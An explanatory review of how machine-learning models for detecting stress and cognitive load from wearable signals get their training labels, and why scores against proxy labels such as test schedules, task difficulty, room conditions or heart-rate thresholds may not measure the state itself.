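# Proxy Labels for Stress and Cognitive State: Do AI Models Trained on Them Measure the State?

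## What a label is and why stress has no ready-made one

Stress detection uses machine learning to infer from signals such as pulse and sweating whether a person is under stress. Closely related work tries to infer cognitive load, the mental effort a task demands of a person at a given moment. Several consumer watches and wristbands already offer a stress reading, and researchers have gathered training data from drivers, office workers, hospital staff and laboratory volunteers.

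Research wristbands from the maker Empatica measure skin conductance four times a second. Skin conductance is how easily the skin carries a small current, and it rises with sweating. The review *Wearable Sensing for Personal Thermal Comfort in the Built Environment* found these wristbands to be the most common devices for measuring it in that field. One minute yields 240 skin conductance readings, along with a pulse trace, skin temperature and wrist movement. Suppose that in one such minute the wearer's pulse climbs from 72 to 95 and the skin conductance drifts upwards. The readings alone don't establish whether the wearer was stressed, so someone has to label the minute. The label could come from an experimenter who knows that the wearer was giving a speech, a programmer who counts every pulse above 90 as stress, or the wearer, answering a question on a phone, and the three may well disagree.

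A label is the answer that researchers supply for a training example. It is a proxy label when they take it from something they assume accompanies the state, such as giving a speech, rather than from the state itself.

### Training and scoring

A supervised model is a formula with many adjustable numbers. Engineers cut the recordings into windows of a minute or more, reduce each window to a few features, such as mean heart rate or the slope of the skin conductance, and pair those features with the window's label. During training, a program computes an output for each window, compares it with the label, and adjusts the numbers to bring later outputs closer to the labels. The engineers then run the model on windows that were not used in training and score it by how often its output matches the label. They usually call the labels in both steps "ground truth" because they treat them as the correct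 answers.

Nowhere in this procedure does the person's actual state appear. Write $s$ for the state, $y$ for the label and $\hat{y}$ for the model's output. The score estimates $P(\hat{y}=y)$, the chance that output and label match, while a user cares about $P(\hat{y}=s)$. The two can differ by as much as the labels are wrong:

$$|P(\hat{y}=s)-P(\hat{y}=y)| \le P(y\neq s)$$

If a model matches its stress/no-stress labels in 90% of minutes and 20% of the labels are wrong, its accuracy about the state could be anywhere from 70% to 90%. It is 70% if the model disagrees with the labels only where they are right, and 90% if it disagrees only where they are wrong. This hardly matters for handwritten digits, because researchers can ask the writer which digit was meant and so keep the labels' error rate small and known. No instrument measures stress directly, so nobody can determine the error rate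 of stress labels in the same way.

In *Stress Detection from Multimodal Wearable Sensor Data*, Schreiber, Cinar and colleagues (2025) had 21 volunteers give a speech, do mental arithmetic and run on a treadmill for six minutes, and labelled the recordings by the experiment's schedule. In the two-class version of the labels, all three activities, including the run, counted as "stress", and the best model matched the labels 89% of the time. The volunteers also rated how pleasant and how activated they felt. After every task, the average ratings were on the calm and pleasant side of neutral, though only just for the arithmetic (5.05 for pleasantness and 4.78 for activation, where 5 is neutral). The 89% therefore shows how well the model matched the experiment's schedule, and whether that counts as detecting stress depends on how stress is defined.

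### Four things that go by the name of stress

Scientists use the word "stress" for at least four things. *More than a feeling* (Epel, Crosswell and colleagues, 2018) separates the stressor, an event or situation such as a job loss or a speech, from the responses it sets off. Among these, the bodily response (a faster heart, more sweat, a release of hormones) is distinct from perceived stress, which is stress as the person feels and reports it. Following Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman, psychologists usually describe the feeling as a judgement that the demands of a situation exceed one's means of meeting them.

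After a passing stressor, the body's hormone system normally returns to its resting state. *A Narrative Review of AI Frameworks for Chronic Stress Detection* describes how repeated or prolonged stressors can instead leave that system active without enough recovery, so that its resting point gradually shifts. Researchers call the accumulated wear and tear allostatic load, and a minute of data could contain at most a trace of it.

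The ergonomics standard ISO 10075-1 uses "stress" for what psychologists call a stressor. As *German version of subjective methods for measuring activation, mental workload, and attention* explains, the standard defines "mental stress" as the sum of outside influences on a person's mind and "mental strain" as their immediate effect on that person.

A practised surgeon in a difficult operation may face a stressor and have a raised pulse while feeling composed. The label "stress" would then fit the situation and the bodily response but not the feeling, even if the labeller made no mistake. Epel and colleagues judge the various measures of stress to be "at best loosely related" and note that few are generally accepted as a gold standard. *Measuring Perceived Stress in Healthy Adults in Daily Life* (Colman, Van Daele and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats the felt and bodily responses as distinct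 processes that run on different timescales. Some researchers have proposed dropping the word "stress" and describing only what the experimenter did to participants. Epel and colleagues object that this would make every study look different from every other and hide what they have in common. It therefore helps readers of detection studies to know which sense of stress a label refers to before they look at the score.

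Cognitive load is different from stress. A person can think hard about a crossword without feeling threatened, or dread medical results while doing nothing that takes much thought. Liu, Chiossi and colleagues (2026), in *Physiological and Behavioral Modeling of Stress and Cognitive Load*, varied the two separately. To vary load, they gave 29 participants easy questions, which about 80% of people get right, and difficult ones, which about 61.5% get right. To vary time pressure, they either showed a 15-second countdown or left it out. Cognitive load is also hard to define. Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022), in *Human Mental Workload*, surveyed the literature on mental workload, a term many authors use interchangeably with cognitive load, and found no universally accepted definition. The definition they propose, which *Modeling Cognitive Load as a Self-Supervised Brain Rate* adopts, begins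 with "the degree of activation of a finite pool of resources, limited in capacity".

Stress and load also differ from arousal, the activation of the involuntary nervous system, which raises heart rate and sweating and has many causes. The psychologist James Russell's circumplex model, which is common in this field, places feelings on two axes, pleasant to unpleasant and calm to activated. Stress and excitement are equally activated, but stress is unpleasant and excitement is pleasant. According to Roos and Slavich (2023), in *Wearable technologies for health research*, current wearables may be unable to distinguish the acute bodily responses to exciting and threatening events. A sensor that tracks arousal well therefore measures how activated a person is, but not whether the feeling is pleasant.

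### The signals and what else moves them

The vagus nerve slows the heart and the sympathetic nerves speed it up. Exercise and psychological stress both shift this balance to raise heart rate, but by very different amounts. In *Differentiating Physical and Psychological Stress Using Wearable Physiological Signals and Salivary Cortisol*, Kaya, Athanassopoulou and colleagues (2026) had six adults cycle hard on one day and do a mock job interview with mental arithmetic on another. Heart rate rose from 68 beats a minute to a peak of 176 during cycling, and to 97 during the interview.

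Heart-rate variability is the variation in time between successive heartbeats, and it often falls under strain as the vagus nerve loosens its hold. A common measure is RMSSD, which for intervals $I_1,\dots,I_N$ between beats is

$$\text{RMSSD}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}(I_{k+1}-I_k)^2}$$

Exercise also lowers heart rate variability. In Kaya and colleagues' Cambridge experiment, it dropped from 210 milliseconds at rest to 18 during cycling, but only to 202 during the interview. The resting value is far above what healthy adults usually show, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. Illness can have a similar effect, and Roos and Slavich suggest checking the wearer's temperature before interpreting a fast, even pulse as stress.

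Skin conductance has a slowly changing level that follows general arousal, plus quick responses to particular stimuli. Heat also raises skin conductance, because people sweat to cool down. *Electrodermal Temperature-Adjusted Electrodermal Activity (EDA) for Stress Detection in Virtual Reality* notes that emotional and cooling sweat start in different parts of the brain. Both change the conductance that the electrodes measure. People often start sweating before they notice they are too warm.

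Movement is a further complication. In *Separating Acute Psychological Stress from Physical Exertion in Biometric Signals*, Bosch (2026) measured its effect on nineteen people who sat, walked or cycled, both with and without a hard memory task during which the experimenter frowned at their mistakes. Their average skin conductance level was 3.38 when sitting quietly, 4.44 when sitting and doing the task, and 4.86 when walking without it. Any cut-off low enough to label the average person doing the seated task as stressed would therefore also label the average person walking without a task as stressed. Bosch still considers skin conductance the most promising signal she tested because the effects of task and movement added up, so a motion sensor could perhaps be used to subtract the effect of movement. In her data, heart rate followed exertion and showed no reliable response to the task.

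Skin temperature usually drops briefly under acute stress because the blood vessels near the surface narrow. A cold room also lowers it. *Reliability Assessment of Wearable Technologies for Physiological Measurements* lists stress, surroundings and physical activity among the things that change skin temperature.

Cortisol, a hormone that researchers measure in saliva, responds more slowly than any of these. In the experiment by Kaya and colleagues, it stayed flat during the interview and peaked 40 to 60 minutes after the task began, so a raised sample reflects something that happened earlier. Hard cycling barely changed it. Cortisol also follows a daily rhythm that peaks in the morning, so a high value at breakfast can occur without a stressor. *Awakening not associated with an increased rate of cortisol secretion* reports automatic measurements from 201 volunteers at home, in whom the hormone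 rose no faster in the hour after waking than in the hour before. Kaya and colleagues held all their sessions in the early afternoon to keep the daily rhythm from affecting their results.

The same caution applies to cognitive load. *Beyond Productivity* (2026), a field study of software developers, notes that movement, mood, surroundings and differences between people also affect these signals, so it adds questionnaires and records of behaviour.

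### Construct validity

Stress is a construct, a state that researchers infer from its signs because nobody can observe it directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the construct it is named after. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) discusses how to defend a measure of a construct when no existing criterion is fully adequate to check it against.

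Their worked example is a questionnaire whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to justify using the scores to predict sweaty palms. But if someone claims that the questionnaire measures proneness to anxiety, there are other possible explanations, for instance that it measures academic ambition. Researchers can decide between these by collecting results that the explanations predict differently. If the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness and with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with vocational aims, ambition becomes a poor explanation.

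Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed two tests of a measure. It should agree with other measures of the same thing, made by methods as different as possible, and it should not track measures of different things. Two skin sensors on the same arm will agree, but this shows only reliability, the agreement of near-identical methods. Both would also respond to a hot room. The second test catches measures that agree with everything. In one data set that Campbell and Fiske re-examined, pupils' ratings of their classmates' courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, although these are different traits. Ratings of courtesy and a word-association test of courtesy correlated at only 0.13. The ratings mostly reflected the rating method. A stress measure should therefore rise along with other signs of stress and not rise when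 its wearer climbs the stairs.

A poor standard can still be useful. Cronbach and Meehl recall that people first judged thermometers by whether they agreed with the sense of touch, which is very fallible, but eventually trusted thermometers more than touch. A stress model could in principle become more trustworthy than its labels in the same way. But people came to trust thermometers because the instruments gave steady melting points, observers agreed on the readings, and a theory of heat eventually explained why they worked. Closer and closer agreement with touch was not the reason. A high score against proxy labels corresponds only to the first step, agreement with touch.

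### Reading the scores

Published scores come in several kinds, and they can diverge sharply. Take 100 invented minutes, 20 of them with the label "stress":

| | Label: stress | Label: no stress |
|---|---|---|
| Model output: stress | 12 | 4 |
| Model output: no stress | 8 | 76 |

Accuracy is the share of all minutes on which output and label match, which here is (12 + 76) / 100, or 88%. This figure is misleading because a model that always outputs "unstressed" would reach 80%. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the shares of stressed and unstressed minutes that the model identifies correctly. These are 60% (12 of 20) and 95% (76 of 80), so balanced accuracy is 77.5%, compared with 50% for the model that always outputs "unstressed".

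The F1 score covers only the stress class. It is the harmonic mean of recall, the 60% above, and precision, the share of the model's stress reports that match the labels (12 of 16, or 75%). Here it is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or about 0.67. The 76 minutes the model correctly classified as unstressed do not affect it. Some papers report the average of the F1 scores for each class, so two F1 scores are comparable only if they were computed the same way.

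A model's overall accuracy can hide poor detection of a single state. In an experiment by Kaya and colleagues, a model using only wearable signals sorted windows into five states with 77.8% accuracy, but it identified only half of the psychological stress windows and classified the rest as quiet sitting. Average recall across the five states was 74%. These percentages are rough because there were only six participants, but the model often missed the state that such devices are advertised to detect.

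The choice of whose minutes to hold back for testing also matters. People differ in resting pulse and in how much they sweat, and a model trained on some of a person's minutes can use those traits to classify the rest. The usual safeguard is to train on everyone but one person, test on that person, and repeat until each person has been tested. Schreiber and colleagues did this, and in their three-way task (rest, exercise, and mental or social stress) accuracy fell below 64% for 3 of the 21 people, which the average does not show. This method tests whether a model works on new people, but it cannot reveal a bad label, because the new person's minutes are labeled by the same rule as everyone else's.

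Researchers disagree about which rule to use. Some label each minute by the situation, such as a Trier Social Stress Test, the standard laboratory procedure behind the mock interview above. Some apply a threshold to heart rate or skin conductance. Others ask people several times a day how stressed they feel. Another group combines several indicators, hoping that their errors differ. And some trust none of these methods, because they doubt that signals of this kind can identify the state at all.

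## Labelling by situation: the test, the task or the surroundings

Labelling by situation means recording what happened to a person and when, regardless of how they reacted. If an experimenter runs a mock interview from 14:10 to 14:20, every minute in between is labelled "stress". This gives the onset to the second. The label isn't derived from pulse or sweating, so if a model can recover it from those signals, they must carry some information about the interview. A label based on a heart-rate threshold doesn't provide that evidence if heart rate is also one of the model's inputs. Because the experimenter causes the situation, she can also put fifty people through the same ten minutes, or put one person through a harmless version on another day and compare.

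The pilot study *TSST-home* compared an at-home version of the Trier Social Stress Test with a placebo version. Researchers usually call someone a cortisol responder if the cortisol in their saliva rises by a set amount. With a cut-off of 2.5 nanomoles per litre, 12 of the 17 participants responded to the real test and none to the placebo. Heart rate and the participants' own ratings also rose more in the real test. The sample was small, but according to the review *The Trier Social Stress Test as a paradigm*, every study it covered found a strong cortisol response. *A meta-analysis of salivary cortisol responses in the Trier Social Stress Test* (Gu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) gathered 65 articles, with 5,171 participants, in which researchers had measured cortisol before and after the test. A laboratory that gives the test to a group of healthy adults can expect their average cortisol to rise.

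### From the Trier test to training labels

*Biological Stress Reactivity and Introspective Sensitivity* gives a typical timetable for a stress test. Participants rest for ten minutes and give a saliva sample. They then have ten minutes alone to prepare a speech for a job interview, five minutes to deliver it on camera to three unsupportive judges, and five minutes of mental arithmetic in front of the same panel. Afterwards they rest for 90 minutes and give more saliva. To turn such a session into training data, researchers split the recording where the phases change. They label rest and recovery "not stress" and preparation and interview "stress", and each window of sensor data takes the label of its phase.

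*Stress Detection Using Wearable Physiological and Sociometric Sensors* (Martinez Mozos, Sandulescu and colleagues, 2026; first published in 2017) labelled sensor data from 18 psychology students by task. Each student answered small-talk questions for two minutes ("How do you find the weather today?"), prepared a job presentation for three, stood up and spoke for five, and then counted backwards from 1,022 in steps of 13, starting again after every mistake. The session ended with two more minutes of small talk. The sensors recorded ten samples a second, and each sample took the label "stress" or "neutral" from the task under way. The average student contributed about 8,500 stress samples, or 14 minutes, which is possible only if the preparation counted as stress. The neutral class comes to nearly nine minutes, but the schedule contains only four minutes of small talk, so other parts of the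 session were presumably labelled neutral too.

Martinez Mozos and colleagues state that they "assume the participant is not stressed during the neutral activities". An anxiety questionnaire before and after the session showed that the students felt more anxious by the end, but not how they felt in any particular phase. The researchers did not ask during the session because the questions would have interrupted the test and reminded people that they were in an experiment. Their models, one for each student, matched 94% of the held-out labels. This test was lenient because they drew the held-out samples at random from the same recording as the training samples, and many were a tenth of a second from a training sample.

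Schmidt, Reiss and colleagues (2018) publicly released WESAD, the most influential data set of this kind, in *Introducing WESAD, a Multimodal Dataset for Wearable Stress and Affect Detection*. *ECG-Based Emotion Recognition Using Beat-Level Complementary Feature Fusion* describes the protocol. Seventeen people took part and 15 gave usable recordings, 12 of them men, with an average age of 27.5. Each wore a chest strap and an Empatica wristband. They read neutral material for 20 minutes, sitting or standing, and this period was labelled "baseline". Watching eleven funny film clips, 392 seconds in all, was labelled "amusement". The Trier test, five minutes of public speaking and five of mental arithmetic, was labelled "stress". Some people watched the films before the Trier test and others after it, and a guided meditation followed both the films and the test.

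The films provide pleasant arousal, so a model that only detects excitement should make mistakes on them, and alternating the order keeps stress from always coming later in the session. Schmidt and colleagues reached up to 93% accuracy when separating stress from the other states and up to 80% when separating all three. WESAD also contains the participants' self-reports, but as Schreiber and colleagues point out, the gold standard was the experimental conditions, not the self-reports. Anyone who trains on WESAD's standard labels therefore accepts its definition of stress as well as its sample of 15 people. Later researchers have often done so, and one group in Schreiber and colleagues' survey matched the 93% with skin conductance alone.

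A phase label also stays constant while the body's state changes. Martinez Mozos and colleagues suspected that their models raised false alarms because people need time to pass from relaxed to stressed and back. Cortisol fits the phases worst. In *Cross Dataset Analysis for Generalizability of HRV-Based Stress Detection Models*, one of the two data sets comes from 74 people who relaxed for 15 minutes, went through 20 minutes of stress and recovered for 10. With the delay that Kaya and colleagues measured, cortisol would still be rising when the recovery phase ended, so the "recovery" label would be nearly backwards if "stress" means the hormonal response, but accurate if it means the stressor.

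### Task difficulty as a label for cognitive load

Research on cognitive load often uses the same method, labelling the person's state by how hard the task is. *A Systematic Review of Ground-Truth Labeling and Prediction* (Das, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) covers 75 studies that applied machine learning to mental workload. In 41 of them (54.7%), the labels came from what the reviewers call objective sources, mainly the level of the task or the person's performance on it, and in a few cases thresholds on bodily signals. Another 21 (28%) used self-reports.

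Memory tasks suit this kind of labelling because researchers can adjust their difficulty. In the n-back task, a person watches a stream of items and says whether the current one matches the item n places earlier. Raising n from one to two or three makes the person hold more in mind, and the value of n becomes the label. Other data sets compare a task with rest. *Why Nonlinear Models Matter* (2025) uses data from CogWear, which labels minutes of the Stroop test as load and minutes of rest as baseline. In the Stroop test, people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. The contrast between the two conditions is large, but it mixes mental effort with every other difference between doing a task and resting.

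Das and colleagues cite a model whose accuracy fell from 95.3% within one level of task difficulty to 72.2% across levels and 53.8% across tasks. Part of the drop occurs because models usually do worse on new data. But two tasks labelled "hard" may not demand the same effort, in which case the label means something different for each.

The difficulty of a question also varies between people. Liu and colleagues' study of web questions took its "easy" and "difficult" labels from published test norms and its stress label from the countdown. Its participants answered about 69% of the easy questions and about 52% of the difficult ones correctly, about ten percentage points below those norms. Unlike many researchers in this field, Liu and colleagues checked their labels by asking participants to rate, after each of the 48 questions, how difficult it had been and how stressed they had felt, on seven-point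 scales.

They then compared the ratings between conditions with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and adds up the ranks of those that go against the trend. If the labels had no bearing on the ratings, that sum would be around 200 for a group this size. It was 10 for difficulty and 40 for the countdown, both far too low to be chance. So the labels matched the average ratings, both for the group and for nearly every participant.

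The labels were less reliable for single questions. Some people reported high stress on easy questions with a countdown and low stress on difficult ones without it. The countdown may also have put more pressure on people during difficult questions, which took 17.1 seconds on average without a timer, while easy ones took 13.5, within the 15-second limit. The countdown and reported stress also went with different signals. Under the countdown, people blinked less and paused the mouse less often. When they reported stress, those changes did not appear, but their pupils were wider and they reversed the mouse's direction more often. Only a higher skin conductance level went with both.

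Liu and colleagues conclude that models do much better when self-reports supply the labels, but the evidence is weaker than the accuracy figures suggest. In a four-way choice, tested on people the model had not seen, their random forest (a vote among many decision trees) scored 46% accuracy with self-report labels and 35% with condition labels. The four conditions were balanced by design, but the self-reported classes were not, so a model can gain accuracy by favouring the common answers. The average F1 score, which gives rare classes equal weight, was similar for both, at 0.32 with self-reports and 0.34 with conditions.

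A more promising repair is to keep the task as the source of the label but adjust it for the person. Das and colleagues report a study by McKendrick and colleagues (2019) that did so with a Rasch model, which gives each person an ability $\theta$ and each task a difficulty $b$:

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

Under the Rasch model, a person with ability $\theta=2$ succeeds 73% of the time on a task of difficulty $b=1$, while a person with ability $\theta=0$ succeeds 27% of the time. A plain difficulty label treats both as equally loaded. Labels built from the Rasch model gave better classification and carried over better to new people and tasks. They require enough scored answers from each person to estimate ability, and these are easy to collect from a quiz but hard to collect from a day of office work.

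### Noise, heat, light and location as labels

Outside the laboratory, researchers don't assign the stressor, so some take the label from the surroundings. In the classic example, *Detecting Stress During Real-World Driving Tasks Using Physiological Sensors*, Healey and Picard (2005) had drivers follow a set route around Boston and treated rest as low stress, highway as medium and city streets as high. Using five-minute stretches of data from 24 drives, they could tell the three levels apart with over 97% accuracy. To check the labels, experts went through video from the drives and computed a distress level for each frame, which rose with road type as expected, according to *Detection of Real-world Driving-induced Affective State Using Physiological Signals* (2019). But the videos showed the road as well as the driver, so the score was partly a second description of the situation.

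More recent work goes further and lets sensor readings of the room set the label. Ta, Farid and colleagues (2026), in *BioEnvSense*, wanted a security system that notices when an employee is likely to make a mistake. They took a data set by Anicai and Shakir (2025), in *A Multimodal Dataset of Cardiac, Electrodermal, and Environmental Signals*, with recordings from 14 people under varied indoor conditions. It had no labels for mental state, so Ta and colleagues made some. They gave each reading of the room a score for how well people supposedly think in it:

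| Temperature | Score | Sound | Score | Light | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 18 °C | 0.3 | 0–30 dB | 1 | 0–500 lux | 0.2 |
| 18–20 °C | 0.6 | 30–50 dB | 0.9 | 500–2,000 lux | 0.4 |
| 20–24 °C | 1 | 50–60 dB | 0.7 | 2,000–10,000 lux | 1 |
| 24–26 °C | 0.8 | 60–75 dB | 0.4 | 10,000–20,000 lux | 0.7 |
| 26–28 °C | 0.5 | above 75 dB | 0.2 | above 20,000 lux | 0.3 |
| above 28 °C | 0.2 | | | | |

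The average of the three is the cognitive score $C$. A stress score $S$ combines heart rate (70%) and skin conductance (30%), each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The overall risk is

$$R = 0.7\,S + 0.3\,(1-C)$$

Below 0.25 the label is "run as usual", from 0.25 "show warning", from 0.5 "limit access" and from 0.75 "inform backup person".

A person with a calm stress score of 0.2, in a room at 22 °C with 300 lux of light and 40 dB of sound, has a $C$ of 0.7 and an $R$ of 0.23, so the label is "run as usual". If the sound rises to 80 dB and nothing else changes, including the person's pulse and sweat, $C$ falls to 0.47, $R$ rises to 0.30, and the label becomes "show warning". Ta and colleagues designed the light scale for outdoor light, but the recordings come from indoors, so an ordinary office with a few hundred lux gets the same score for light as it would get for noise above 75 dB.

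These labels also lack the independence that made situation labels attractive, because the model receives all five readings used in the formula. In cross-validation, the model matched the labels 80% of the time on average and 84% at best. Ta and colleagues write that the labels lack construct validity and that the model predicts "a theoretical risk state".

*A Distributed Model for Stressors Monitoring Based on Environmental Smart Sensors* (de Ramón-Fernández, Ruiz-Fernández and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that monitors a person's surroundings but not the person. The researchers put sensors for noise, air quality, temperature, humidity, pressure and movement into an office and a restaurant at the University of Alicante. They called the readings "key stress indicators", and the software sent an alert when one left a preset range. They trained no model, and they say that stress has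 many causes and that the system only informs people about their surroundings. They tested whether the data arrived and how fast the server coped with up to 500 simultaneous connections, but did not ask the diners about stress. They describe the restaurant as more relaxed than the office, yet suggest that a user might want to avoid its noise and bustle.

In a small study from June 2026, *Multimodal Physiological Assessment of Contact-Rich Physical Human–Robot Interaction Under Varying Environmental Conditions*, Chen, Wang and Deng tested whether loud or hot rooms do produce a response. They had 12 people guide a robot arm along a path on a corrugated board for three minutes at a time, in all 18 combinations of three temperatures (18, 24 and 30 °C), two noise levels (40 and 85 dB) and three light levels. They measured mental effort from fast and slow oscillations in pupil width, and arousal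 from the skin conductance level, and standardised both within each person.

Raising the noise from 40 dB, the level of a quiet room, to 85 dB, where US workplace noise guidelines begin to apply, did not detectably change the pupil measure or skin conductance. The pupil measure averaged 0.00 in the quiet and −0.06 in the noise (p = 0.73), and skin conductance averaged 0.12 and −0.01 (p = 0.35). Light made no detectable difference either. Temperature did affect skin conductance, which averaged −0.77 at 18 °C, 0.51 at 24 °C and 0.45 at 30 °C, but it did not reliably change the pupil measure. Tracing errors averaged between 8.4 and 8.7 millimetres at all three temperatures.

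The values in the *BioEnvSense* table drop from 0.9 to 0.2 between the two noise levels and are far lower at 30 °C than at 24 °C. In Chen and colleagues' data, by contrast, the comfortable and hot rooms give similar results, and the cool room differs from both. Chen and colleagues interpret the rise as extra effort to cope with the heat. Sweating to cool down would explain it just as well, and differences between visits may have contributed because each temperature was tested on a separate day.

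The null result for noise needs some caution because, with 12 people, only a large effect would have shown up reliably, and three minutes of steady white noise differs from an afternoon next to a drill. The participants also rated their comfort after each trial, which could have revealed whether the noise bothered them, but Chen and colleagues did not test those ratings against the conditions. They found only that comfort was almost unrelated to performance. The study doesn't rule out stress from noise, but it does show that an 85 dB reading is not enough to conclude that the person wearing the sensors is responding.

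### Exposure is not response

The same objection applies to the Trier test, though less strongly, because not everyone responds to it. *The Trier Social Stress Test as a paradigm* reports that cortisol doubles or triples in 70–80% of people, and *Is the Mannheim Multicomponent Stress Test a viable alternative* reports a meaningful rise in more than 70%. The share is lower in some groups. In *The Reaction to Social Stress in Social Phobia*, 31.5% of the healthy participants did not respond, and neither did 47.1% of the patients, even though they fear speaking to strangers. *Effects of Aerobic Exercise on Cortisol Stress Reactivity* found that only 13 of 25 inpatients with depression responded. Of the 16 studies in *Salivary cortisol reactivity to stress in pregnancy* that used the test, only eight found a significant response, though half had altered the procedure, for instance by keeping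 participants seated or not having them deliver the speech.

Suppose that three in four people have a cortisol response, and that this response is the state a detector should find. A perfect detector would then correctly disagree with a quarter of the "stress" labels. In Martinez Mozos and colleagues' data, about 62% of the samples have the stress label, so the perfect detector would match only about 84% of all labels ($1 - 0.25 \times 0.62$). Their model matched 94%. Either the students responded unusually often, or the model recognised the interview by something that non-responders share with everyone else. That could be a faster pulse, which a person can have without a cortisol response, or it could be talking and standing up.

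Whether a "stress" label is correct depends largely on what "stress" means. Someone whose cortisol stays flat may still feel dreadful, in which case the label is right about perceived stress but wrong about the hormone. "Not stress" labels can also be wrong. The patients with social phobia already had higher cortisol than the healthy group 45 minutes before the test and again just before it, so a resting baseline can include stress about the coming test.

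Defenders of situation labels have long known about non-responders, so they check whether the procedure worked. A check on the group's average, like the one by Liu and colleagues or the anxiety questionnaire by Martinez Mozos and colleagues, shows that it worked in general. Checking each person also identifies the non-responders, whom researchers can then drop or analyse separately. For example, *Effects of Lactococcus lactis subsp. cremoris YRC3780 daily intake*, a trial of a bacterial supplement in 27 healthy men, found that 15 responded to the Trier test and 12 did not. Among the responders, those taking the supplement had lower cortisol 40 minutes after the test than those taking a placebo (4.2 against 7.6 nanomoles per litre). The non-responders showed no significant rise, so they could hardly have revealed such an effect.

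Cortisol works less well for correcting training labels. The trial counted a rise of 1.5 nanomoles per litre or 15.5% as a response, whereas other researchers require 2.5 nanomoles. In the *TSST-home* study, lowering the cut-off from 2.5 to 1.5 raised the share of responders from 70% to 82%, so two of the 17 people would get different labels from the same data. Cortisol also changes too slowly to correct labels minute by minute, so researchers can use it to question a whole session but not to identify which part of the speech was frightening.

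Dropping non-responders also removes the best available test of whether a model detects the stress response or only the speech. These participants gave the same speech, in the same posture, before the same panel, but their cortisol did not rise. Keeping them and changing their labels to "not stress" would preserve the test, but the labels would then depend on a measurement of the body instead of the schedule, and the researcher would have to defend a cut-off.

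## Labelling by bodily threshold

To label by threshold, a researcher picks a signal from the wearer's body, sets a cut-off and labels every window beyond it "stress". Someone who gives a speech during the experiment without any bodily reaction is then labelled "not stress", whereas labels based on the experiment's schedule would mark everyone who gives the speech as stressed. If "stress" means the bodily response, rather than the event or the feeling, a threshold on pulse or sweating measures part of the stress itself.

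The method is most useful where researchers cannot plan the stressor in advance. Ahmadi, Sasangohar and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Occupational Stress in Intensive Care Unit Nurses*, analysed recordings from 23 nurses who wore Empatica wristbands through a 12-hour shift. They could not hand out questionnaires at regular intervals, because interrupting a nurse can endanger a patient, and they rejected cortisol samples as too intrusive. The wristbands recorded while the nurses worked.

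Rott, Kiran and colleagues (2025), in *STREL*, make a similar argument about studies that last for days or weeks. They write that a questionnaire works well after each planned laboratory task but becomes unwieldy in daily life. The review *Toward Emotion Recognition From Physiological Signals in the Wild* finds no gold standard for detecting stress outside the laboratory and lists field researchers who used bodily measures instead. Myrtek and colleagues, for example, studied 29 blue-collar and 57 white-collar workers, using heart rate to measure total strain, movement to measure physical strain and heart-rate variability to measure mental strain.

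People under strain may also fail to report it. *Low self-reported stress despite immune-physiological changes in paramedics during rescue operations* is a study of paramedics on 24-hour shifts, and its title gives the finding. An advocate of bodily labels can argue that a questionnaire alone would have missed the strain. But the paramedics may have felt fine while their bodies were working hard, in which case each measure was right about a different thing.

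A cut-off can also be set for each person. *Stress Monitoring Using Wearable Sensors* notes that one participant's normal heart rate can overlap with another's rate under stress. With a fixed cut-off of 90 beats a minute, someone who rests at 88 would count as stressed after standing up, and someone who rests at 52 might never count as stressed. Measuring the rise from each person's resting level avoids this problem.

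### Setting the cut-off

*When Seconds Count* (2026) describes a virtual-reality system that trains inexperienced doctors to work under pressure and intervenes, for instance with breathing guidance, when they become too stressed. The system first records one minute of rest. After that, it looks for three signs:

- heart rate more than 30% above the resting value
- SDNN, the standard deviation of the intervals between heartbeats, below 35% of its resting value
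- skin conductance in the range that the system treats as stressed

It raises an alert when at least two of the three signs are present. The 30% cut-off for heart rate comes from earlier research in which heart rate rose by more than 35% on average under acute stress. Because the cut-off is so close to that average, it will miss many stressed people whose heart rate rises a little less than most, unless both of the other signs appear.

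The SDNN criterion looks stricter still. Brisinda, Picerni and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid assessment of cardiac autonomic modulation and adaptive stress responses*, analysed heart recordings from 104 healthy people, including 16 police officers who were also recorded during realistic tactical training. SDNN averaged 31 milliseconds across the whole group in five-minute stretches of ordinary daily activity, and 15 milliseconds in the officers during the most stressful scenario. That is a fall to about half, well short of the required fall to 35%. Average heart rate rose 63%, from 84 to 137 beats per minute. The comparison is rough, since the daily figures come from everyone and the stress figures only from the officers, but it suggests that a typical officer would meet the heart-rate criterion and miss the SDNN one, so the alert would depend on skin conductance.

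The labels also depend on that one minute of rest. A trainee with a resting heart rate of 65 beats per minute crosses the cut-off at about 85. If she is already nervous when she puts the headset on and the system records 85 as her resting rate, she has to reach 111.

Ahmadi and colleagues also used a skin-conductance threshold, but to detect responses rather than to label stress. They counted a quick rise in skin conductance as a response if its amplitude reached 0.1 microsiemens, and discarded amplitudes above 10 microsiemens as errors. The lower limit separates real responses from small fluctuations, but it doesn't identify stress, because a pleasant surprise can produce the same response. They took their stress labels from an index computed from heartbeats.

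### The Baevsky index and the Kubios index

The index goes back to Soviet and Russian space medicine and takes its name from Roman Baevsky. To compute it, a program collects the intervals between heartbeats over a minute or more and sorts them into a histogram. The formula is

$$SI=\frac{AMo}{2\cdot Mo\cdot MxDMn}$$

where $Mo$ is the most common interval in seconds, $AMo$ is the percentage of all intervals that fall in that most common bin, and $MxDMn$ is the difference between the longest and the shortest interval. As *Physiological Measures of the Mental Workload* (2025) explains, the histogram becomes narrow and sharply peaked in stressful situations. The peak raises the top of the fraction and the narrow base lowers the bottom, so the index climbs.

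Suppose a calm person's most common interval is 0.90 seconds, 30% of the intervals fall in that bin, and the range is 0.30 seconds. The index is 30 / (2 × 0.90 × 0.30), or about 56. Later, when the same person is under strain, the most common interval is 0.70 seconds, 50% of the intervals fall in that bin, and the range is 0.18 seconds. The index is now about 198.

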